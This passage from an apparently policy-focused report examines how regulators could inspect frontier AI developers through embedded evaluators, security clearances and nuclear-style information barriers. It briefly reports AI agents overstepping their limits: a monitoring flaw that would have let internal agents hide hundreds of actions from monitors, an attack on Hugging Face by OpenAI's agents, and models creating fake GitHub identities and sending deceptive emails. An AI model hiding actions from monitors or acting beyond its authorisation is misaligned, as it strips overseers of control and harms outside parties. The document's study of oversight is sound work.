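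OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says these assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics have the stronger argument. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz fairly points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, and that the four organisations are good choices. The programme can improve on outside testing and still be less than Altman promised.

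The narrow scopes may hinder the search for AI-automated research more than the missing Slack accounts do. None of the four tasks includes checking who approved OpenAI's experiments. An assessor might come across unapproved launches while studying a training run, but checking for them would be outside the job OpenAI gave it.

### What reviewers have found so far

The most useful results come from a smaller pilot at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the ones that affected its working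 safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

This pilot was close to a clean-room review. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had.

It made sense to withhold a list of unfixed vulnerabilities in a monitoring system, but there is less reason to hide that something was redacted, because an attacker learns almost nothing from that.

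According to its list of updates, METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since gaining employee-level access. The 20 October review covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the 5 November review covered the risks from automated research. So at least one embedded evaluator has examined the subject a regulator would care about and published something about it. OpenAI's programme is newer. Transluce's six weeks run into January and Apollo's four months run into the spring, so their main reports are unlikely to appear before 2027.

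Time is a serious constraint for reviewers. When METR and Redwood investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

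A clean room could make reviewers more dependent on the developer, because the only AI systems available to search the records on a computer with no internet connection might be the developer's own. The reviewers would then be relying on a developer's model to find evidence about how the developer uses its models. They could avoid this by bringing their own software, as Transluce may do to some extent, but the developer would want to check it first for anything that could copy files.

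### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

Under both programmes, the developer chooses who examines it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face attack, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

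A regulator could remove most of this pressure by appointing the reviewers itself. It could keep a list of qualified people and assign them to developers. A developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, as parties in a patent case can, but should not be able to object to one for being harsh in an earlier review.

Payment is harder, because reviewers with the right skills are expensive and a new agency may be short of money. Several sources of funding are possible:

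- **The developer pays the reviewer.** Anthropic does this with Accenture, which has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. The arrangement appears to fail the test in the evaluators' letter, which objects to other significant commercial ties.
- **Donors pay.** METR says that it takes no money from large laboratories, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It does accept free access to their models. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, say that METR is still too close to Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement.
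- **The state or a dedicated fund pays.** According to Clubic, Anthropic thinks this should happen eventually. A levy on developers, which New York and Illinois already plan to use to run their laws, would supply the money without letting any developer decide who gets it.

A levy looks like the best of these options for enforcing a ban, though it would not remove social ties. Evaluators often know developers' safety staff, and a regulator that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might have no evaluators left.

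A possible acquisition can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That was not improper, but an inspector should not discuss a sale to the company it is inspecting. OpenAI's protocols provide for assessors to disclose conflicts and observe cool-off periods.

### What reviewers take with them

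Reviewers can remember what they read even if they take no files with them. The added risk is probably modest for a small team. If 500 employees can read a training method, and each has the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of passing it on as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 39.4%. Adding six evaluators with the same chance raises it to 39.7%.

Evaluators may be somewhat riskier than employees, because they have no shares in the company and may also visit its rivals. Attackers also target evaluators' organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. If evaluators keep their work on the developer's hardware, a break-in at their own office would expose less.

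Rules on later employment can discourage reviewers from favouring a possible employer or stop them from taking secrets to a competitor, and a regulator needs to be clear about which it wants. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency, because an examiner who hoped to be hired might go easy on the bank. The rule doesn't protect the bank's secrets, since the examiner may join a competitor immediately. Anthropic compares its programme to bank examination, but someone reviewing an AI developer also needs to be restricted from joining its rivals.

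If rivals catch up as fast as estimated earlier, a one-year bar would outlast most secrets, and a two-year bar would last nearly as long as the advantage from even a tenfold saving in computing.

A developer in California might struggle to bar reviewers by contract from working for any frontier developer for a year, because the state voids most agreements that stop a person from working for a competitor. A statute could create an exception for reviewers. The bar would also make the job less attractive, since reviewers would give up a very large salary for that year. A regulator may have to pay them during that time, or recruit academics and people near the end of their careers.

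### What changes when a law grants access

Contracted reviewers need the developer's consent to return. A law granting them access would let them return regardless of what they had reported. It could also penalize false answers, stop the developer from choosing which employees reviewers may meet, and require the developer to produce records.

Private conversations with staff would benefit most from legal protection. METR proposed in October that developers allow them, but Apollo can't speak freely with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI has approved that person. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that month believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A statute could protect any employee who speaks to an appointed reviewer, so that staff would not have to guess what their employer would tolerate.

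A law could also give the regulator the whole report and confine redactions to the public version. Transluce's unredacted findings now go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can pressure OpenAI's managers but can't enforce a ban. A regulator with the same report could act on unpublished evidence.

The regulator would then hold a document like the 61-page account of OpenAI's vulnerabilities. To limit what an intruder could find, it could keep only the conclusions, such as the dates of the 65 violations and how the reviewers established them, and leave the technical evidence at the developer's office. The law would have to require the developer to preserve that evidence in case the developer contested a violation.

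In the United States, compulsory inspection would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not object before a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The Court allows inspections with fewer safeguards in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but a developer would argue that AI research isn't one of them. Legislators could meet this objection by offering a quick hearing before a judge, though the developer would need to preserve its records in the meantime so that it couldn't alter them before the inspection.

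Voluntary agreements have the large advantage of speed. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices about a month after Amodei's pledge, while a statute might take years. Legislators can also copy tested terms from the contracts. They would do well to start with METR's right to comment on redactions and to leave out Apollo's need for the company's attestation.

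## Security clearances and classified handling

A law that sends reviewers into a frontier developer could also require them to hold security clearances. An evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement today mostly risks a lawsuit, but one who leaks classified information can go to prison. Developers might show more to reviewers who face that penalty.

Classified information is information that a government restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. In the United States, most classification rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. To classify information, an authorized official must decide that its disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The levels, in order of increasing damage, are confidential, secret and top secret.

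Classification has several practical effects:

- Readers need a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know the particular information. A reviewer cleared to inspect one developer can't browse another's files.
- They read the material in approved rooms and on approved networks, which have no connection to the public internet.
- An official or contractor who knowingly takes classified documents home can get up to five years in prison. Giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten.

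### Whether a government can classify a company's research

Executive Order 13526 allows classification only if the information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. A developer's training recipe normally doesn't qualify, because the developer invented it with private money and decides who may see it. Similarly, the security rules for federal contractors let officials classify a company's independent work only if it contains classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

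The government could classify research that it paid for. It can also classify what its own staff write about a developer. If an agency tests a developer's model with secret questions, it can classify the score even though the developer owns the model.

Records that a developer hands to a regulator are a harder case. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency can regulate access to its own copy, but the developer can still email the original to anyone, so the agency probably doesn't control the information in the order's sense. The agency can still get much of the protection of classification by storing the unclassified records on a classified network, where only cleared staff can open them.

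Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person came up with it. In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify parts of a privately developed method for enriching uranium with lasers.

The courts have never settled how far the Atomic Energy Act can restrict private speech. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

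Congress could declare frontier training methods secret in the same way, but it would struggle to define them. Very few people have a legitimate reason to design a warhead, whereas universities and ordinary companies worldwide train neural networks with related methods.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing a patent on it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The Act also covers inventions made without government money, and inventors can claim compensation. But it applies mainly to inventions disclosed in patent applications, and a developer that protects a training method as a trade secret does not file a patent application for it.

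Both laws stop information from spreading, but a regulator would still need a separate power to obtain a developer's records.

### Clearing a person and a company

Anyone applying for a security clearance needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor them. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance.

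The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most background investigations for clearances, was taking about eight months on average for a new top-secret clearance in 2025. If a regulator began clearing reviewers on the day a developer broke a 14-day wait before using a new model for research, the developer might release the model's successor before the reviewers could start. Interim clearances can shorten the delay, but a regulator would do better to keep a pool of reviewers who already hold clearances.

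A company that stores classified material needs a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor. Its senior managers must get personal clearances, and the government examines whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. The company must declare any foreign holding of 5% or more of its voting shares, as well as foreign debts and income. A foreign stake doesn't automatically disqualify it, because the government may accept safeguards such as a board resolution that excludes the foreign investor from classified work or, for a foreign-controlled company, a board of cleared American citizens.

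These checks could be awkward for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken money from Gulf state investment funds, and much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London.

Clearing foreign employees is the bigger problem, because only US citizens can get a full clearance. The government can give a noncitizen with rare skills access to particular classified information, but not to anything top secret. A developer whose research became classified would have to remove many of its researchers from their own projects.

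In June 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

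The government has also offered to help developers vet staff. In a memorandum in early June, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing companies to secure the most advanced models, and listed help with "personnel vetting" as one option. In their article, Khawam and Schnabel favour vetting people according to the risk of their role rather than excluding foreigners. Such vetting would reduce the risk of theft by insiders, but it would not clear an outside evaluator to inspect a developer.

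If clearances were required only for the regulator's staff, developers could keep their foreign researchers. Interviews would still be difficult when the regulator's suspicion came from classified intelligence, because its staff could not tell an uncleared engineer what had prompted the question.

### Protection without a clearance

American law has several categories of protected information that fall between public and classified. Some exist specifically to protect sensitive information from private companies.

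| Category | What it protects | Who may read it | Fit with AI research records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified information | Unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy tells agencies to protect | People with a lawful government purpose | Sets handling rules, but does not by itself block a public records request |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | Trained people with a need to know | Poor, because it covers only voluntary submissions |
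| Safeguards information | Security arrangements at civilian nuclear sites | People with a need to know who pass a background check | Good as a model, but the law covers only nuclear sites |

The scheme for protected critical infrastructure information offers strong secrecy but would make enforcement harder. Public records laws don't cover the information, and an official who leaks it can go to prison. To encourage companies to report their weaknesses, however, the scheme promises that regulators will not use the reports against them. If a developer volunteered the log of its 65 launches without prior approval, the regulator could not use that copy to punish it and would need to obtain the evidence independently.

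Safeguards information, a category that includes nuclear plants' security plans, is a better model for an AI law. Plant operators have to produce the plans, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use them to enforce its rules. People who read safeguards information generally need a background check that includes fingerprints, but not a security clearance or American citizenship. Anyone who discloses it without permission can face civil or criminal penalties, whether or not they work for the government.

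The existing category covers information about guards, alarms and locks at nuclear sites, so Congress would have to create a similar one for AI. The new category could cover agent transcripts, experiment logs and descriptions of monitors, but still allow publication of conclusions such as the number of unapproved experiments. It would also let a regulator use foreign evaluators and share records with state officials who have no clearance.

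### The testing framework that the White House kept secret

The US government already keeps parts of its frontier AI oversight secret, though mostly its own rules. In June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a process for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

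Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August but refused to publish it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

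People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers would store a model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their employees' access. Officials from several agencies would take part.

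Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that limiting employees' access could affect internal deployment, which earlier proposals often overlooked. The effect would probably be small, because officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. By then, a developer may have used the model in its research for months. A cyber benchmark also does not show who approved the developer's experiments.

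There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the process secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train its model to pass, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers most dangerous. A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government an early look at new capabilities, which could help with both cyberattacks and defence. Governments would also want to keep that advantage private.

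These arguments are much stronger for the benchmark than for the rules. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security News Wire), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker. But he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without them, people can't tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had friends in the White House.

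Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued to obtain the framework, adds that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Its *Complaint* (2026) also questions how voluntary the system is. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer that remembers this might hesitate to decline a nominally voluntary review.

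Secrecy may also favour the companies that have seen the framework. The large developers know roughly what officials expect and can plan a release around it. Semafor found industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

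According to Nolan, developers of open models also worry that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But open developers avoid the delay of a review, so the framework could help some of them catch up. Nobody outside the process can tell which effect is larger while the rules remain secret.

### What the lawsuit has produced

Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It says it wants the rules, the terms of participation and the names of participants, not the classified benchmark.

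The White House science office provided 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little beyond the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

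- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages, discusses the agencies' legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. He may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a record after a member of the public has requested it, if a senior official is personally involved in the decision or directs it.

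The messages about trusted partners are more relevant to AI research records. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes, and it claims the national security exemption for these messages too. A court could therefore have to decide whether information that began as a company's private data is now "under the control" of the government. If the government won on that point, a regulator would have a better argument for classifying the records developers send it. The government could also win more narrowly, by arguing that its selection of partners is its own work.

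Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The government disagrees and also relies on exemptions for presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation.

### Classified testing with developers

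Developers were working with cleared testers before the June order. Since 2024 Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, test whether its Claude models give dangerous help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff could not judge this alone, because the information that makes an answer dangerous is often classified. The agency's experts prepared a shareable list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter for suspicious conversations. Cleared experts can therefore share useful results without revealing the classified information behind them.

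That arrangement protects the government's secrets from the developer. A regulator inspecting research practices would mostly need to protect the developer's secrets, and it could use the same approach by releasing a finding without the developer's method.

Testing under the new framework may have begun. The withheld messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, according to Bot Mutiny, so the government was still clearing partners for early access almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. The government didn't say in its letter which companies take part or which models the framework covers.

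CAISSI, a small Commerce Department centre that evaluates new AI models, has stopped publishing its research. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, says that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the link might bring the centre more money. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

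Intelligence agencies may gain a larger role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House task force that has 120 days to report on federal oversight of AI. Fakti.bg's *Белият дом създаде група за рисковете и бъдещето на ИИ* reports that the task force will examine how the government learns about security breaches and other AI incidents. The White House still expects the industry to keep the main responsibility for managing risks.

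### Whether clearances would help detection

A developer might be more willing to open records it would otherwise withhold, such as a model's architecture, if everyone who reads them must hold a clearance. That requirement also reduces the number of people who can read them. Suppose 200 people outside the frontier developers can interpret a training log. If half are US citizens, half of those are willing to be vetted and 80% of those pass, the regulator can choose from 40. Some of the 40 will have conflicts of interest, and others will want to publish their research without asking a government office first.

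The effect on detection depends on whether better access makes up for lost expertise. A violation leads to action only if the reviewer sees the relevant record, recognises what it means and can get the finding to someone with the power to respond. With invented probabilities for each step, the comparison might look like this:

| Review team | Sees the record | Recognises the violation | Gets the finding to someone who can act | Overall chance |
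|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleared experts | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Cleared staff with less expertise | 95% | 50% | 70% | 33% |
| Cleared experts | 95% | 80% | 70% | 53% |

In this example, clearances improve detection only if the regulator can recruit cleared people as skilled as the uncleared ones. The extra access may do little to help detect simple violations, since an inspector can compare launches with approvals without learning any training methods.

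The third step is harder for cleared reviewers because they can't freely pass on what they find. A federal reviewer could not send a classified finding to California's Office of Emergency Services unless its staff had clearances and a secure way to receive it. A developer contesting a fine might need cleared lawyers to see the evidence. METR, which can now publicly dispute a redaction, might have to submit its report to a government office before publishing it.

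Sharing classified information with allies is also slow, because officials must approve its release to each foreign government. An October Pentagon memo, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*, blames outdated classification procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security warns in the same article that over-classified information may not reach coalition partners who need it.

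Publishing test results can help other testers. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took against real people and organisations during its tests, including fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails. Other testers could then check their own systems for the same behaviour. If the institute had classified the result, many of them might never have heard of it.

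Executive Order 13526 contains two rules that could limit the damage. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law or to prevent embarrassment, although courts usually defer to them on what counts as a national security risk. They must also mark which parts of a document are classified, normally paragraph by paragraph. A reviewer could put the number and dates of the unapproved experiments in an unclassified paragraph and the methods under test in a classified one. An AI law could require this separation and set a deadline for publishing the unclassified part, so that a regulator could not withhold the whole report because of a few classified lines.

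## Information barriers from nuclear warhead inspection

A reviewer with a security clearance still reads the secret and can remember it. Since the 1990s, arms control researchers have been developing machines that would let an inspector check a secret object without seeing the measurements.

Information barriers address a problem that arises when a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads. The country could put something else in a sealed container, call it a warhead and keep the real one. An inspector could test the claim by measuring the radiation from the container, but detailed measurements would also reveal facts about the warhead's design. The host country can't agree to share those facts, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries build such weapons.

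An information barrier is a device or procedure that takes in secret measurements and lets out only a simple result, such as pass or fail.

### From the detector to the light

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a barrier for checking plutonium. A measurement would run as follows:

1. The host places a sealed container inside a shielded enclosure.
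2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which depend on the isotopes (variants) of plutonium present. Another counts neutrons, which helps to establish the mass.
3. A very simple computer analyses the data and compares the results with thresholds that both sides have agreed.
4. The display shows only a yes or no for each threshold.

The computer has no hard drive and holds the secret data in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Shielding stops radio signals from carrying data out. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power to erase the data.

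### Attributes and templates

The attribute method tests whether particular properties of an object meet set thresholds. Langner and colleagues' system checks for the presence of plutonium, for less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (typical of weapons material), and for a minimum mass. But a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three tests even if it had never been part of a warhead.

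The template method compares the object with a trusted reference, so it can also detect a wrong shape or a missing part. But the inspector first needs a genuine warhead as the reference. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests picking a weapon at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Both sides must then guard that reference for as long as they want to use it.

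In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) office for the project, explains why the United States, Russia and the IAEA chose to check attributes. Confirming that an item was a particular model of warhead would have raised much greater security concerns and required templates that the IAEA could trust. The three parties therefore settled for checking secret plutonium items without establishing that they came from warheads.

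### Why both sides distrust the machine

The host has to trust that the machine does not store or transmit the measurements. The inspector has to trust that the light shows the real result, because a machine built by the host could have a hidden switch that turns the light green for any object. Precautions that protect one side can create risks for the other. For example, an inspector would like to take the machine apart after using it, but the host can't hand over a component that may still hold secret data.

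The Russian-built version of the system, the AVNG, addressed part of this problem with two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode, they saw only the lights. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the computer doing the measurements received no information about which mode was in use, so it could not be programmed to give correct results in one and false results in the other. If it gave correct results for known samples in open mode, inspectors had good reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

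### What the two initiatives built

The Trilateral Initiative ran from 1996 to 2002. American experts demonstrated one prototype information barrier in 1999 and another, outside the initiative, in summer 2000. Langner and colleagues report that both had intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, where engineers could have seen the cause. In secure mode, the barrier hid diagnostic information from the engineers trying to repair it.

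According to Shea, the initiative ended because the new American and Russian governments lost interest, not because of a technical obstacle. Work on the AVNG continued, and Russian scientists demonstrated it in Sarov in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the system gave the correct lights for every item tested. These included 3.5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, which passed all three tests, and an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The system also shut down as intended when staff opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

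The American observers never entered the secure area. They watched videos in a conference room. To check that the recordings were new, they telephoned the operators and asked them to "smile and wave at the camera", and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on film. These checks were good evidence that the video was recent, but weaker evidence about what was inside the machine.

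Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began a joint project in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The information barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it, and they sealed and tracked the containers as the host took the mock weapon apart. However, they could not confirm that the object was the declared weapon in the first place. The two governments call this the "initialization problem".

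They also found a practical way to build trust in the equipment. The barrier consisted of standard parts, and an inspector could ask the host to swap any of them before use and could take the removed part away to examine it.

The partners later tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. But *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still calls the barrier a research tool and warns that it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

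### A measurement with nothing to steal

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Barak, Glaser and Goldston argue that any barrier that uses electronics to hide measurements is at risk of tampering and snooping. They propose a template method that never records the secret measurement. The method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

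The host fires neutrons through an object at a set of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count that a true warhead would produce. Suppose the agreed total is 100:

| Detector | Preloaded count | True warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 70 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 110 |
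| Edge | 45 | 55 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

Every true warhead gives 100 at both positions, so the inspector learns nothing about how many neutrons pass through each part of it. The fake gives 110 at the centre, because it lets through too many neutrons there.

The host could try to cheat by preparing a special centre detector with a preload of 60, so that the fake also reaches 100. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the trusted reference and which on the item under test. If the special detector ends up on the reference, the total is only 90. The host has at most a one in two chance of going undetected. After five rounds, each with new detectors and a new random choice, that chance is at most one in 32, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

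Neutron counts vary randomly, and this variation could also leak information. If the preload were always exactly 70, all the variation in the total would come from the 30 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and an inspector could work out that number from repeated tests. The host can prevent this by varying the preload randomly around 70, as neutron counts do. The total then varies like any neutron count with an average of 100, whatever the warhead's design.

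That variation has a standard deviation of about 10, so a total of 110 would no longer prove that the item was a fake. The inspector needs larger counts. If all the numbers were 100 times larger, a true warhead would give about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100, and a fake that gave 11,000 would be obvious.

The scheme's detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. When the scheme came out, it was unclear whether it would work in practice. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reported that the team still had to make its neutron source stable enough and find out whether an inspector could distinguish new counts from preloaded ones.

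Two years later, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used such detectors to confirm that two arrangements of blocks, standing in for warheads, were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Other researchers have proposed hiding a warhead's design with a filter that the host makes and keeps secret. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* found in simulations that such a measurement could take less than a second.

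Zero-knowledge methods still don't solve the initialization problem. If the reference and the tested item are identical fakes, the inspector will see a match.

### A barrier for approval records

An AI regulator could use the same idea to check whether people approve experiments, as in the hypothetical law described earlier. A sealed computer at the developer's site would do the following:

1. It receives copies of the launch and approval records through cables that carry data in only one direction.
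2. For each launch, it looks for an earlier approval by an authorised person for the same experiment settings.
3. It counts the launches that have no such approval.
4. At a fixed time each month, it shows a red light if the count exceeds an agreed limit and a green light otherwise.
5. It erases its copies. The developer keeps the originals in case of a red light.

This design uses both nuclear methods. It applies an attribute test when it compares the number of failures with a limit, and a template test when it compares an experiment's settings with those in the approved proposal, which serves as the reference.

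The regulator and the developer would both read the program beforehand. The regulator could then test it in an open mode with invented records, including some with no violations and some with approvals that came a minute too late. As with the AVNG, the program should have no way to detect whether it is running in a test or a real inspection.

A limit of zero would probably cause too many false alarms. Suppose clerical errors make one in 1,000 properly approved launches look unapproved. In a month with 3,000 launches, the chance of at least one such error is 95%, so an honest developer would nearly always get a red light. With a limit of ten, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.03%, but a few real violations could go undetected each month.

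The developer with 65 missing or late approvals would get a red light under either limit. The regulator would not know how many violations there were or who was responsible, so it would need human reviewers, bound to secrecy, to examine the records before it could fine anyone. The barrier would still be useful, because those reviewers would not have to visit developers whose lights were green.

Like any check of approval records alone, the barrier would miss managers who approve experiments without reading them.

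### What one bit can reveal

A set of k yes-or-no answers has only 2^k possible combinations, so it carries at most k bits of information on average. Finding the exact number of violations among 3,000 launches would take 12 questions, because 11 answers can distinguish only 2,048 possibilities and 12 can distinguish 4,096. A monthly light therefore reveals at most 12 bits a year, while a year of agent transcripts contains many millions.

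But the number of bits disclosed doesn't measure the value of the information. A one-bit answer may be a valuable secret, such as whether a developer's new flagship model does most of its reasoning without writing it down. Seven yes-or-no questions could reveal the percentage of mathematics in a developer's training data, by asking whether it is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and so on.

Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal secrets when combined. If a barrier showed each day whether any training run had used more than a set amount of computing, a year of answers would reveal when the developer trained its largest models. Norway and the United Kingdom drew a similar lesson from their 2009 exercise, warning hosts that answers to individual requests may become sensitive in combination.

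The zero-knowledge scheme suggests a rule for choosing questions. Every genuine warhead gives a total of 100, so the total reveals only that the warhead is genuine. Similarly, a regulator should ask only questions that every law-abiding developer would answer the same way. "Did unapproved launches exceed the limit?" meets this standard, but the question about unwritten reasoning does not unless the law forbids such reasoning. The law should also fix the list of questions in advance, so that an inspector can't use each answer to choose a more revealing question.

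Besides the light, the computer's processing time could leak information. If the computer took longer to process more records, an observer could estimate how many experiments the developer had run. Showing the result at a fixed time avoids this.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The most important difference from warhead inspection is that AI developers write the records being checked. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which the host cannot change. The host can try to deceive the detector with shielding or other radioactive material, but this takes physical effort and other instruments may detect it. A developer's employee can backdate an approval or delete the record of a launch, and an information barrier that works perfectly will still show a pass.

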